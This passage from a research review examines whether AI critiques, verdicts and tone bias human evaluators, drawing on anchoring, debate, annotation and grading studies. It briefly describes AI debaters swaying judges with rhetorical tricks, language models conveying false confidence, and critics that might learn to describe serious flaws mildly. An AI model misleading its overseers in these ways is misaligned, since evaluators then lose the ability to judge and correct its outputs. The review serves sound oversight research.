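The regression takes direction into account, but it can overstate the AI's influence. The AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate both tend to be near the truth, so they would be correlated even if the pathologist never looked at the AI's. If the AI were as accurate as the pathologist, and the pathologist made completely new errors each time, the AI's coefficient could approach 0.5 even if the AI had no influence. In practice, someone who misjudges an image once will probably misjudge it the same way again, so the distortion here should be smaller. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown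 how much smaller.

The pathologists probably used the AI. Their average error fell by about 17%, from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, although practice might explain some of that. Averaging their own estimates with those of an equally accurate AI that made unrelated errors would have reduced their error by about 29%. The AI may have been wrong on many of the same images, or the pathologists may have followed it at the wrong times.

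Estimates can also improve on average while the decisions based on them get worse. One kind of DNA test needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 67 of 560 judgements, the pathologist moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that the AI improved the pass-or-fail decision.

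### Does more time weaken the pull?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people need time to move away from an AI's answer. They recruited 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, based on details such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more while shown an AI's prediction.

For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Workers disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67% of the time when they had 25. Disagreement rose by an estimated 1 percentage point or so per extra second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The effect is in the expected direction, but it could be very small.

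A second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group who worked without the AI. The researchers removed three useful details from the AI's data but left them visible to the workers, so the workers could correct it. The AI was right about 60% of the time. On students for whom the AI was wrong and had low confidence, workers without the AI were right 61.8% of the time, while workers who saw its prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time.

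When workers with the same amount of time were also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, their accuracy on those students rose to 43.8%, still 18 percentage points below that of the group without the AI. Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in every group, because the gains when the AI was right roughly equaled the losses when it was wrong.

### Following good advice is not a bias

Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that these workers had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and chosen practice examples on which it was that accurate. But in the first experiment, its actual accuracy on new students was 66.5%, and the reversed predictions reduced that to 58.3%.

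The formula that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring helps to explain the objection. They describe a person's belief as a combination of the evidence about the student, the AI's prediction and the person's prior expectation:

> Odds of passing = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational person weights each source properly, so α, β and γ are all 1. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the AI counts for more than it should. Confirmation bias means γ is above 1.

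Suppose a worker has no prior expectation, and the student's details make failing three times as likely as passing. The AI predicts a pass, and the researchers have told the worker that it is 85% accurate. At that accuracy, the prediction gives odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of passing. Dividing by three leaves odds of about 1.9 to 1, so the worker should follow the AI. If the AI is really 66.5% accurate, the final odds of passing are only about 0.7 to 1, and the worker should predict a fail. The worker's mistake in following the AI comes from the accuracy figure the researchers gave, and β is still exactly 1.

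Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, but did not estimate β. Agreement rises with β, as they say, but it also rises with how accurate people believe the AI is. Collins adds that we can't tell from disagreement whether someone started from the AI's answer and adjusted it, or deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

The effect of time doesn't establish bias either, because a worker with 25 seconds has better evidence of their own than one with 10 and should rely less on the AI even without bias. The results with confidence labels fit the objection fairly well, because workers followed the AI's unreliable predictions less often once they knew which ones were unreliable.

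Even if the objection is right, workers with the AI still did much worse on the students it got wrong, and a developer who collects their answers gets those errors whether or not they were reasonable. The objection does affect the choice of remedy. Telling people the AI's actual accuracy may be enough if they overestimate it, but they may need a different procedure if they give the AI too much weight even when they know its accuracy.

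Collins argues that people more often follow algorithms too little than too much. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants could alter a statistical model's forecasts. The changes made the forecasts worse in one group and made little difference in another. He also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a fair warning against assuming that less influence from a critique is always better, although people may have less reason to trust a critic that misses many flaws than an accurate forecasting model.

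### How much weight should a verdict get?

Suppose the evaluator's score and the critic's verdict are both estimates of the same true score. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent. Let σ_E² and σ_C² be the variances of the evaluator's and the critic's errors, which measure how widely those errors are spread. If the evaluator gives the verdict a weight of *w*, the final score has an error variance of:

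> (1 − *w*)²σ_E² + *w*²σ_C²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, so −2(1 − *w*)σ_E² + 2*w*σ_C² = 0. Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

> *w* = σ_E² / (σ_E² + σ_C²)

If the critic and the evaluator are equally accurate, the best weight for the critic's verdict is 0.5. If the critic's errors have twice the evaluator's standard deviation, their variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 0.2. If the critic's errors have half the evaluator's standard deviation, the best weight is 0.8. A measured weight of 0.5 could therefore be too high, too low or exactly right.

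People usually move less than halfway towards advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that puts the average at about 30% of the way, and other studies that found 45% for advice from algorithms and 54% among general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an algorithm's help. The paper treats movement beyond 30% as a sign of anchoring. But the 30% figure only describes how people typically respond to advice, and showing that 50% is too much would require knowing how accurate the AI was.

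The available figures suggest that the average weight pathologists gave the AI's estimate was reasonable. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 of the 531 judgements where the two were not equally close, so they were roughly equal in accuracy, with a slight advantage for the AI. The formula would then recommend a weight of about 0.5 or a little more, and the regression gave 0.44.

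It can also explain the effect of the countdown. Without the AI, the pathologists' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they had to hurry. If the AI's average error was also 13.6, and average errors are a fair guide to standard deviations, the best weight for the AI's estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. The measured coefficient rose by a very similar amount, from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers conclude that time pressure strengthened anchoring, but people whose own estimates are worse should rely more on advice. Less reliable first estimates would also raise the AI's coefficient in the regression, even if the pathologists gave the AI no more attention.

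The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologists' first estimate, and still 0.30 when it was further away. The pathologists didn't know which estimates were bad, and someone who can't tell good advice from bad has to give both some weight, so the 0.30 doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't ignore bad advice. The gap between the two coefficients is also hard to interpret, because sorting the images this way puts many of the pathologists' worst first estimates into the group where the AI was closer. They would probably have done better on those images the second time anyway, which would bring them nearer to the AI's estimate without its help.

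Real critiques often break the assumptions behind the formula. A critic trained to find faults may be too harsh on average. Suppose the critic's and evaluator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, but the critic's verdicts are also 2 points too low on average. The best weight for the critic's verdict then falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. An evaluator who knew about the harshness could add the 2 points back, but one who doesn't know and keeps the weight at 0.5 will give scores that are 1 point too low on average.

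The evaluator and the critic may also make the same mistakes, perhaps because both are impressed by fluent writing. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes:

> *w* = (σ_E² − ρσ_Eσ_C) / (σ_E² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Eσ_C)

If the critic and the evaluator are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.5, but combining their opinions helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the critic's errors have twice the standard deviation, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best weight from 0.2 to zero. The verdict of a much weaker critic that shares the evaluator's blind spots may therefore not be worth using.

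### Numbers that carry no information

The clearest way to answer the objection is to use a number that people know is uninformative. They should then give it no weight, so any effect it has on their estimates is a bias. The wheel-of-fortune experiment did this, because people believed the number was random. Collins himself calls this a nice feature of the experiment.

Irrelevant numbers can affect experts too. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that such numbers had large effects on doctors' judgements of probability. Holding the doctors accountable for their answers did not reduce these effects. However, the doctors' choices of treatment did not differ between the high and low anchors.

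Results are mixed for judgements of quality, which are closer to what an evaluator does. LMU Munich's *Anchoring effects in the evaluation of scientific articles* describes two surveys in which researchers assessed papers. In the first, information about citations affected the ratings but a randomly generated access code did not. The code may have been a weak test because it is easy to ignore. In the second survey, which controlled better for the papers' actual quality, random numbers did affect the ratings. The team is planning a third survey, on the effect of peer reviews.

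Evaluators who think a randomly chosen verdict is genuine have a reason to use it, so its effect on their scores doesn't by itself show a bias. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from other reviewers, whom the researchers had invented. It may have been reasonable for them to move towards what looked like a colleague's opinion. To show a bias, the experimenter would have to tell evaluators that the verdict was random, or tell them truthfully how accurate the critic is and check whether they give its verdict more weight than that accuracy justifies.

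### Do reviewers stick to their own first score?

Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring without using a random number. Two groups of reviewers ended up with the same information, but one group had to give a score before it had all of it. If the groups' final scores differ, the early score must have affected them.

The 108 participants were doctoral students or researchers in computer science. Each reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites. The paper's main result was a rise in ratings from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale, shown in an animated graph. For half of the participants, the animation was stuck on its first frame, where the rating had risen only to 2.23. After these participants submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their reviews.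 Because the fault was in the display, participants had no reason to punish the paper's authors for it.

| Average score | First score, frozen graph | Revised score, working graph | Comparison group, working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Reviewers who had seen the frozen graph ended up with nearly the same scores as the comparison group, and Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring. The difference between the groups disappeared entirely on the narrower score, which covered how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions.

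The results for the overall score are less conclusive. The revision closed about three quarters of the original gap, from 0.52 points to 0.13. The researchers also calculated how often a random member of the comparison group would give a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, counting ties as half. With no anchoring, this should be 50%. It was 59% for the first scores and 50% for the revised ones, but the 95% interval for the revised scores runs from 40% to 61%. Because that range includes the original 59%, the experiment can't rule out even very strong anchoring in the overall score.

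Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small, because scores varied more than they expected. Some participants also said they couldn't tell whether even the better result was impressive. Among the 13 least confident reviewers in each group, revised scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 in the comparison group. This might mean unsure reviewers keep their first score, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

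The anchor was also the reviewer's own opinion, so the result does not show that people resist a verdict from someone else. The result matters for critiques mainly because many proposals ask evaluators to record a score before they see the verdict. Clinging to that score would protect evaluators from a bad verdict but also stop them from correcting a real oversight. The experiment found no clear sign that reviewers cling to their first scores, at least when new facts plainly contradict what they first saw. In the experiment with teaching videos, however, experts who had their own ratings seldom revised them, whether the AI was right or wrong.

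The same design could test how a critique's verdict affects the overall score. Some evaluators would read a critique that ends with "3 out of 10", and the experimenter would then tell them that the number belonged to a different answer. Others would read the same comments without a number. Both groups would have the same relevant information, so lower scores in the first group would be due to score anchoring.

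### From bare numbers to written critiques

Some features of the psychology experiments probably make anchoring stronger than it would be in a review. *Anchoring effect*, a handbook chapter on the standard method, describes how participants compare the target with the anchor before estimating it, such as by saying whether the average winter temperature in Antarctica is above or below −17 °C. Participants therefore have to consider the anchor, whereas an evaluator can skim past a verdict. Most people also know very little about Antarctic temperatures, while an evaluator has the whole answer in front of them.

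The reasons given in a written critique could also strengthen its verdict's effect on the overall score. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, a wrong verdict significantly reduced accuracy when it came with evidence and reasoning, but not on its own. Severe or confident wording may strengthen the effect further.

A critique's reasons also make it easy to count the same flaw twice. Suppose an evaluator would give an answer 6 points. A critique points out a real flaw that justifies lowering the score to 5, then ends with a verdict of 3, and the evaluator settles on 4. Measured from 6, the weight of advice is 2/3, but the flaw itself justified half of that movement. Measured from 5, the weight of the verdict is 0.5. If the critic based its verdict only on the flaws it listed, and the evaluator has already judged how serious they are, most of the drop from 5 to 4 is hard to justify.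 A weight that is sensible for a score given without reasons may therefore be too high for a verdict that follows a list of flaws.

The verdict might still give the evaluator information that the comments don't. It may reflect weaknesses that the critic detected but didn't write down, or a better assessment of how serious a flaw is. The verdict may also show a new labeler how the project uses its scale. The difference between a 5 and a 6 is partly a matter of convention, unlike a count of tumour cells. A labeler who moves towards the critic's scale could become more consistent with other labelers without becoming better at judging answers.

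Even when the score moves too far, the decision that depends on it may not change, as with the doctors whose treatment choices stayed the same. If a developer only wants to know which of two answers is better, verdicts that lower both scores by a point leave the ranking unchanged, but a critic that is wrongly harsher on the better answer can reverse it. Suppose an evaluator would give the better answer a 7 and the worse one a 6, but the critic gives them a 4 and a 6. With a weight of 0.4 on each verdict, the scores become 5.8 and 6.0, and the evaluator prefers the wrong answer.

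## Does a critique's tone matter apart from its content?

Tone probably matters somewhat, but few experiments have tested it directly on critiques. The closest evidence comes from studies of teachers correcting grades, people judging debates between AI models, and readers of book reviews. These studies measured judgements and impressions, so they don't show whether a harsh critique makes evaluators miss more of the flaws it doesn't mention.

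### What a clean test needs

A clean test would give two groups of evaluators the same output and the same list of flaws, and change only the wording. Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. A critic could describe the flaw in two ways:

A mild critique might read, "The function divides by the length of the list, so an empty list causes a crash. This is a small oversight that would be worth fixing."

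> Severe: "The function divides by the length of the list, so an empty list causes a crash. This is a glaring error that should never have happened."

Both versions give the same cause and consequence in the same number of words, but "glaring" is partly content because it conveys how serious the critic thinks the flaw is. Other aspects of tone are also hard to separate from content. Changing "causes a crash" to "might cause a crash" makes the critic sound less confident, but it also changes the claim. To test length, a longer critique should repeat the same point, since a second reason would be new information. Technical vocabulary is easier to isolate, because "fails on degenerate input" means much the same as "crashes on an empty list".

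The experimenter should use both serious and trivial flaws and describe each in both tones. If severe wording lowers scores equally for serious and trivial flaws, it has made evaluators harsher without helping them tell the two apart. Planting another flaw that neither version of the critique mentions would show whether tone affects how evaluators search for other problems. A severe comment could make them suspect the rest of the work and search harder, or convince them that the answer has already failed and they can stop.

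Changing a text's tone while keeping its conclusion and approximate length seems feasible. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on replies that told someone they were in the wrong. AI models rewrote 50 human replies and 50 AI replies to sound more open to the other person's view while keeping the verdict. On average, the human replies became 6.5 words longer and the AI replies 0.6 words shorter. Participants saw both versions side by side, which makes the difference in tone obvious, so in a test of critiques each evaluator should see only one version.

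### Teachers and harsh AI grades

People sometimes cite an experiment with Greek teachers as evidence that evaluators challenge harsh AI verdicts less. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), each of 1,339 teachers saw one student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The 5 was harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the 5, then asked for their own grade.

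| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's suggestion | AI's suggestion | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Suggestion 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too low, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers thought the suggestion came from an AI, after adjusting for factors such as the teacher's subject, county and experience. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

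Teachers challenged a harsh AI grade less than the same grade from a colleague, but no less than they challenged a lenient AI grade. Their final grades were closer to the fair grade when the AI grade was too harsh than when it was too lenient, perhaps because many teachers prefer to grade generously.

The finding of no effect for lenient grades is also uncertain, because its interval includes an increase of 0.30, the same as the estimate for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two situations in a combined analysis, but the separate estimates alone don't establish one.

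The paper suggests that harshness makes an AI seem competent, and that teachers then leave its grade alone. In its analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect for harsh grades. But teachers rated ability after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

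The experiment is evidence about how a verdict's direction and source affect the score. It doesn't test tone, because "harsh" here means that the number was too low. Teachers read no critique, and the wording never changed.

A larger trial may come closer to separating tone from content. The registration for *Teacher Biases and AI* describes a plan to recruit 3,000 teachers and give 500 of them a "fair" AI assistant and another 500 a "harsh" one. If the harsh assistant also points out more faults, the trial will still mix the two.

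### Rhetoric in AI debates

In AI safety via debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway that decision. They had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four tricks. Sometimes that side was accusing the real culprit, and sometimes it was accusing the other suspect.

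As preregistered, 400 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for a correct answer. The researchers excluded 29 who read implausibly fast and 2 who couldn't recall what the story was about, which left 369.

| Trick | What changed | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The side kept returning to one early point | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
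| Overlooked fallacies | The side used flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | The side put ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | The side added another reason and supporting facts | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Combined, the four effects shifted judgements by 8.6 points towards the side using the trick (interval 2.9 to 14.2). None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that they differed from one another.

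Only the jargon condition comes close to testing tone alone. The verbosity condition added information, so a longer argument may have persuaded people because it gave them another reason. The anchoring and fallacy conditions changed how the side structured its argument or reasoned from the facts. The jargon result is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. Only 75 people judged those debates, and reliably detecting a shift of 7 points would take about 360.

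The combined result is also uneven across the two sides. The side that spoke first was chosen by 67% of people when it used a trick and by 50% when its opponent used one. The 8.6 points are half of that gap. But 71% chose the first side when neither side used a trick, so its own tricks had no visible benefit, while its opponent's tricks lowered its share by about 21 points. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so the imbalance may be partly chance.

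The researchers had also selected the debates for their potential to sway people, keeping a rewritten debate only if the trick moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. An ordinary critic that happens to use technical language might therefore have less effect.

Only 30% of the people who saw a trick correctly identified the side using it. They chose that side less often than everyone else (48% compared with 63%). Spotting the trick may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it only after people had decided, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Familiarity with the particular trick made no difference.

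Tone could matter more or less in a debate than in a single critique. It could matter less because an opponent can expose an overblown claim, whereas nobody answers a critique. It could matter more because the debate participants never saw the original story and had to rely on what the two sides told them. An evaluator can check a critique against the output, for example by running a function on an empty list, and so has less need to judge the critic by its language. Participants also chose between two suspects, so a small effect of tone could reverse an undecided person's choice, whereas it would shift a score only slightly.

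### Confidence and hedging

Tone also includes how sure the critic sounds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled studies have found uncertainty language can change how much people rely on AI models. The effect seems to depend on what the uncertainty is attached to.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how uncertain an AI was about its answer. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more overall but didn't help them detect its errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing it for the relationships the answer described also lowered their confidence, and it led them to click fewer links and search the web less, though they agreed with the AI no more often.

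The drop in checking is the most relevant result for critiques. If a critic marks two of its six comments as uncertain, the evaluator may check those two and assume the other four are correct. The evaluator may also take the hedging as a sign that the critic examined the whole output carefully. The experiment tested answers rather than critiques, so this is only a possibility, but the result suggests that hedged comments could narrow what evaluators check even if they make the score more cautious.

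Confident language may also mislead evaluators because AI models often use it when they shouldn't. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, creating a risk that people rely too much on wrong answers. If a critic sounds sure about everything, its confidence doesn't help an evaluator much in judging which of its claims are right.

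### Do harsh critics seem more competent?

Teresa Amabile's "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983) studied the related question of how negative book reviews affect people's opinions of the reviewer. She edited *New York Times* book reviews to be positive or negative and asked people to rate the reviewers, according to the blog post *The cruelty incentive* (2023). According to the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, people considered the negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert, but less likeable. This held even when independent judges had rated the positive review's content as better and more forceful.

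Direct replications are hard to find, and the abstract mentions earlier research with apparently contradictory results. The experiments measured what people thought of the reviewer, not of the book. Someone may admire a harsh critic's intelligence without giving the book a lower score. The edits also changed the reviewers' opinions as well as their tone, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

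Harsh criticism may impress evaluators less when it comes from an AI. A human reviewer who attacks a well-known book takes a social risk, which readers could see as a sign of confidence or independence. An AI critic takes no such risk, and an evaluator who knows it was told to find faults has little reason to be impressed when it finds them.

Feedback on AI reviews of scientific papers suggests that harshness can also put people off. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), users agreed with 68% of the comments that an AI reviewer listed as weaknesses, compared with 78% of those on its to-do list. They also found the system less helpful when it seemed more critical. The difference in agreement may not be due to tone, because the two lists contained different comments, and "add an example" is easier to accept than "the argument is unconvincing". The system may also have been wrong more often when it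 was harsh. These results don't contradict Amabile's, since readers can consider a critic clever and still find the criticism unhelpful.

A balanced critique could itself affect scores. Wang and colleagues gave four people the same AI critique of a paper, and the four rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the many strengths and weaknesses listed in the critique may have anchored people towards a borderline score. With only four people and one version of the critique, the study can't establish whether tone played any part.

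### When tone carries real information

An evaluator may be right to respond to a critique's tone. A well-calibrated critic should sound more severe about worse flaws, so making the tone uniform would remove useful information.

Suppose a share *p* of the flaws a critic flags are serious. The critic uses severe wording for a share *a* of the serious flaws and a share *b* of the minor ones. Then:

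> P(flaw is serious | severe wording) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

Suppose 20% of flagged flaws are serious, and the critic uses severe wording for 80% of the serious flaws and 20% of the minor ones. A severely worded flaw then has a 50% chance of being serious, and a mildly worded one has about a 6% chance. If a serious flaw should lower the score by 4 points and a minor one by 1, an evaluator who can't judge the flaw independently should deduct an average of 2.5 points after severe wording and about 1.2 after mild wording. This 1.3-point gap comes entirely from tone, but it isn't a bias, because the tone is evidence of how serious the flaw is.

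If the critic instead uses severe wording for 90% of serious flaws and 70% of minor ones, a severely worded flaw has only about a 24% chance of being serious, and the justified gap in points falls to about 0.5. If the critic uses severe wording equally often for both, the gap is zero. Whether a given response to tone is sensible or biased can therefore depend on the critic.

Requiring a critic to find fault weakens the signal, as with OpenAI's critic, which had to criticize even perfect summaries. The extra comments are mostly about minor flaws or none at all, so *p* falls. If *p* is 5% and the critic's wording habits don't change, a severely worded flaw has only about a 17% chance of being serious. The requirement may also push the critic to exaggerate, which raises *b*. But if the critic remains calibrated, tone becomes more useful in one respect. A criticism alone no longer shows that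 anything is wrong, so a phrase like "this is a very minor point" may be the evaluator's best clue that the output is fine.

Critics may also learn to describe serious flaws mildly if users prefer gentler reviews and developers train critics on those preferences. Evaluators would then be wrong to find a mild tone reassuring.

Tone should also matter less once the evaluator has examined the flaw. An evaluator who has confirmed that a function crashes on an empty list, and knows that the program never passes it one, can judge how much the flaw matters whether or not the critic called it "glaring".

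Evaluators can more easily learn whether a critic's tone is reliable than how many flaws it misses, because they can look at the flaws it flags and check whether the severely worded ones are worse. But this check takes expertise, and evaluators who can't tell a serious flaw from a minor one have the most reason to rely on tone.

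## Does adding more evaluators or an AI judge correct the bias?

Adding more evaluators or an AI judge mostly doesn't correct the bias if they all read the same critique or see the same verdict. Averaging scores or taking a majority vote removes errors that differ from one evaluator to the next, but a shared critique pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. When people correct a machine's suggestions, they often agree with each other more, but their accuracy rises in some studies and falls in others. Earlier scores and verdicts also sway AI judges, including those that can check the evidence themselves.

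### Three people and one critique

Suppose three people review the same answer independently, and each finds a certain flaw with probability 0.4. All three miss it with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so at least one of them finds it 78% of the time. If a critique that doesn't mention the flaw lowers each person's chance to 0.2, at least one finds it only 49% of the time. It would take seven such people to get back to 78%.

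Even the 49% holds only if the three people's misses are independent. If the critique leads them all to check the same parts of the answer, they will tend to miss the same things, and in the extreme case three people will find the flaw no more often than one, 20% of the time. Some overlap seems likely, because in Tufano and colleagues' experiment the developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for those without it.

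These figures count a flaw as found if anyone reports it. Projects that keep only what a majority reports lose many more of the unflagged flaws:

| | One person finds it | Any of three find it | At least two of three find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40% | 78% | 35% |
| Critique shown, flaw unflagged | 20% | 49% | 10% |
| Critique shown, flaw flagged | 90% | over 99% | 97% |

A majority vote works well for removing false alarms raised by a single evaluator, but it also removes real flaws that only one careful evaluator noticed. After evaluators have read an AI critique, these are often the flaws that the critique did not flag.

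### How many opinions a panel is worth

For scores, suppose each of *n* evaluators has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average score is then:

> σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If the errors were independent, it would be σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent evaluators:

> Effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

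Five raters are equivalent to 2.8 independent raters at a correlation of *r* = 0.2, and to 1.5 at *r* = 0.6. Adding raters soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.6, even a hundred raters are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

A shared verdict can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose evaluators working alone are right on average and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The critic's verdict on one answer is 2 points too low, and every evaluator gives it a weight of 0.4. The final scores are then 0.8 points too low on average, and their standard deviation falls to 0.6 points because each evaluator keeps only 60% of their own error.

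| Mean squared error | No verdict | Verdict 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of five evaluators | 0.20 | 0.71 |

For a single evaluator, the bad verdict doesn't change the overall error, because the new bias (0.8² = 0.64) exactly offsets the smaller spread (0.6² = 0.36). For a panel of five, it more than triples the error. An experiment that compares individual evaluators could therefore make a critique look harmless, while a project that averages five ratings would lose most of the accuracy it gained from averaging. Its managers might not notice, because their raters would disagree with each other less than before. If the verdict were exactly right, the panel's error would instead fall to 0.07.

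Evaluators also share the rules of their task, which can bias them just as a critique can. In the labeling experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, some people had to supply a correction for every AI label they marked as wrong. They made fewer corrections than the others and missed more errors. Adding evaluators wouldn't cancel the effect of a rule like this, because it pushes all of them in the same direction.

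### Agreement and accuracy when people correct a machine

Language researchers have long used software to label text first and then paid people to correct the labels, a method called pre-annotation. In the early 1990s, the team behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of labelled English text, tested it for labelling each word's part of speech. Two people agreed on 92.8% of words when they labelled the text from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the software's labels. Correcting was also more accurate, as the error rate was about 50% higher when people started from scratch.

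*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) tested the effect of less accurate software. Two annotators labelled 50 sentences by hand. Later they labelled the same sentences again, starting from a program's output. The program was 96.4% accurate for one half of the sentences, and a different program, 81.6% accurate, was used for the other half.

With the good program, agreement between the annotators rose from 0.947 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weaker annotator's accuracy rose by 3 points, but the stronger one's didn't improve. With the poor program, agreement hardly changed, and the stronger annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. That drop is only about 12 extra errors in 523 words, which Fort and Sagot thought were lapses in concentration because they were so obvious. Some of the weaker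 annotator's gain may have come from practice, because the hand labeling always came first.

Whether a second annotator helps depends more on the kind of error than on the number. Without help, the stronger annotator's errors were mostly random. With the good program, they became more systematic. For example, the annotator marked past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program often made. A second annotator can catch random errors, but one who corrects the same output is likely to leave the same systematic errors in place.

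Because every word needs a label, this task can't show whether people overlook things the software left unmarked. Fort and Sagot cite earlier work claiming that annotators marking names in text overlooked those the software hadn't marked.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied a harder task, in which annotators also mark the word that each word depends on grammatically. The five annotators had months of experience. Four of them worked on each of the 360 sentences: one labelled it from scratch, a second reviewed that labelling, and the other two each corrected the output of a different program, Turbo or RBG.

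Both programs got about 82% of words right when measured against the from-scratch labels. But each program beat the other when the labels were made by correcting its own output. Turbo scored 89.2% to RBG's 84.9% against the corrected Turbo output, and RBG scored 87.9% to Turbo's 84.4% against the corrected RBG output. A developer who tests a critic against ratings that people gave after reading its critiques should expect its score to be inflated in the same way.

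The fifth annotator then compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the from-scratch version 57% to 64% of the time. If those preferences were right, the labels made by correcting Turbo's output were about 2 percentage points less accurate than the from-scratch labels at identifying which word depends on which. Part of that gap may come from extra review, since two people had worked on each from-scratch version and only one on each correction.

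Most of the harm came from suggestions that only one program had made. When a person accepted one of these and it differed from the from-scratch label, the fifth annotator preferred the from-scratch label 74% to 85% of the time, compared with only 52% to 58% when both programs had made the suggestion. Disagreement between two critics may therefore be a useful warning. However, each program also scored higher against the other's corrected output than against the from-scratch labels, so people evidently accepted some mistakes that both programs made.

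### When there is no right answer to check

Many of the ratings that developers collect depend on judgement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers on one such task. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

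When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose only 40% of the themes it would have suggested. When they did, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen showed the suggestions. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without seeing the suggestions, and up to 38% after seeing them. The number of quotes given one theme, that people based their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

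This is the most direct evidence that a majority vote of five workers doesn't remove the influence of a shared suggestion, but it doesn't show that the labels got worse. Workers had 20 themes to keep in mind, and a suggestion may have reminded them of one that applied. They did no worse on the test questions that checked their understanding of the task, and they felt more confident. Nobody can tell whether their accuracy rose, because the only standard is other people's judgment.

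GPT-4 still scored higher when the crowd had seen its suggestions. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the crowd's themes it found with how many of its own themes the crowd accepted, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

| | Agreement, without → with suggestions | Accuracy, without → with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 92.8% → 96.5% | Improved (error rate about 50% higher without) |
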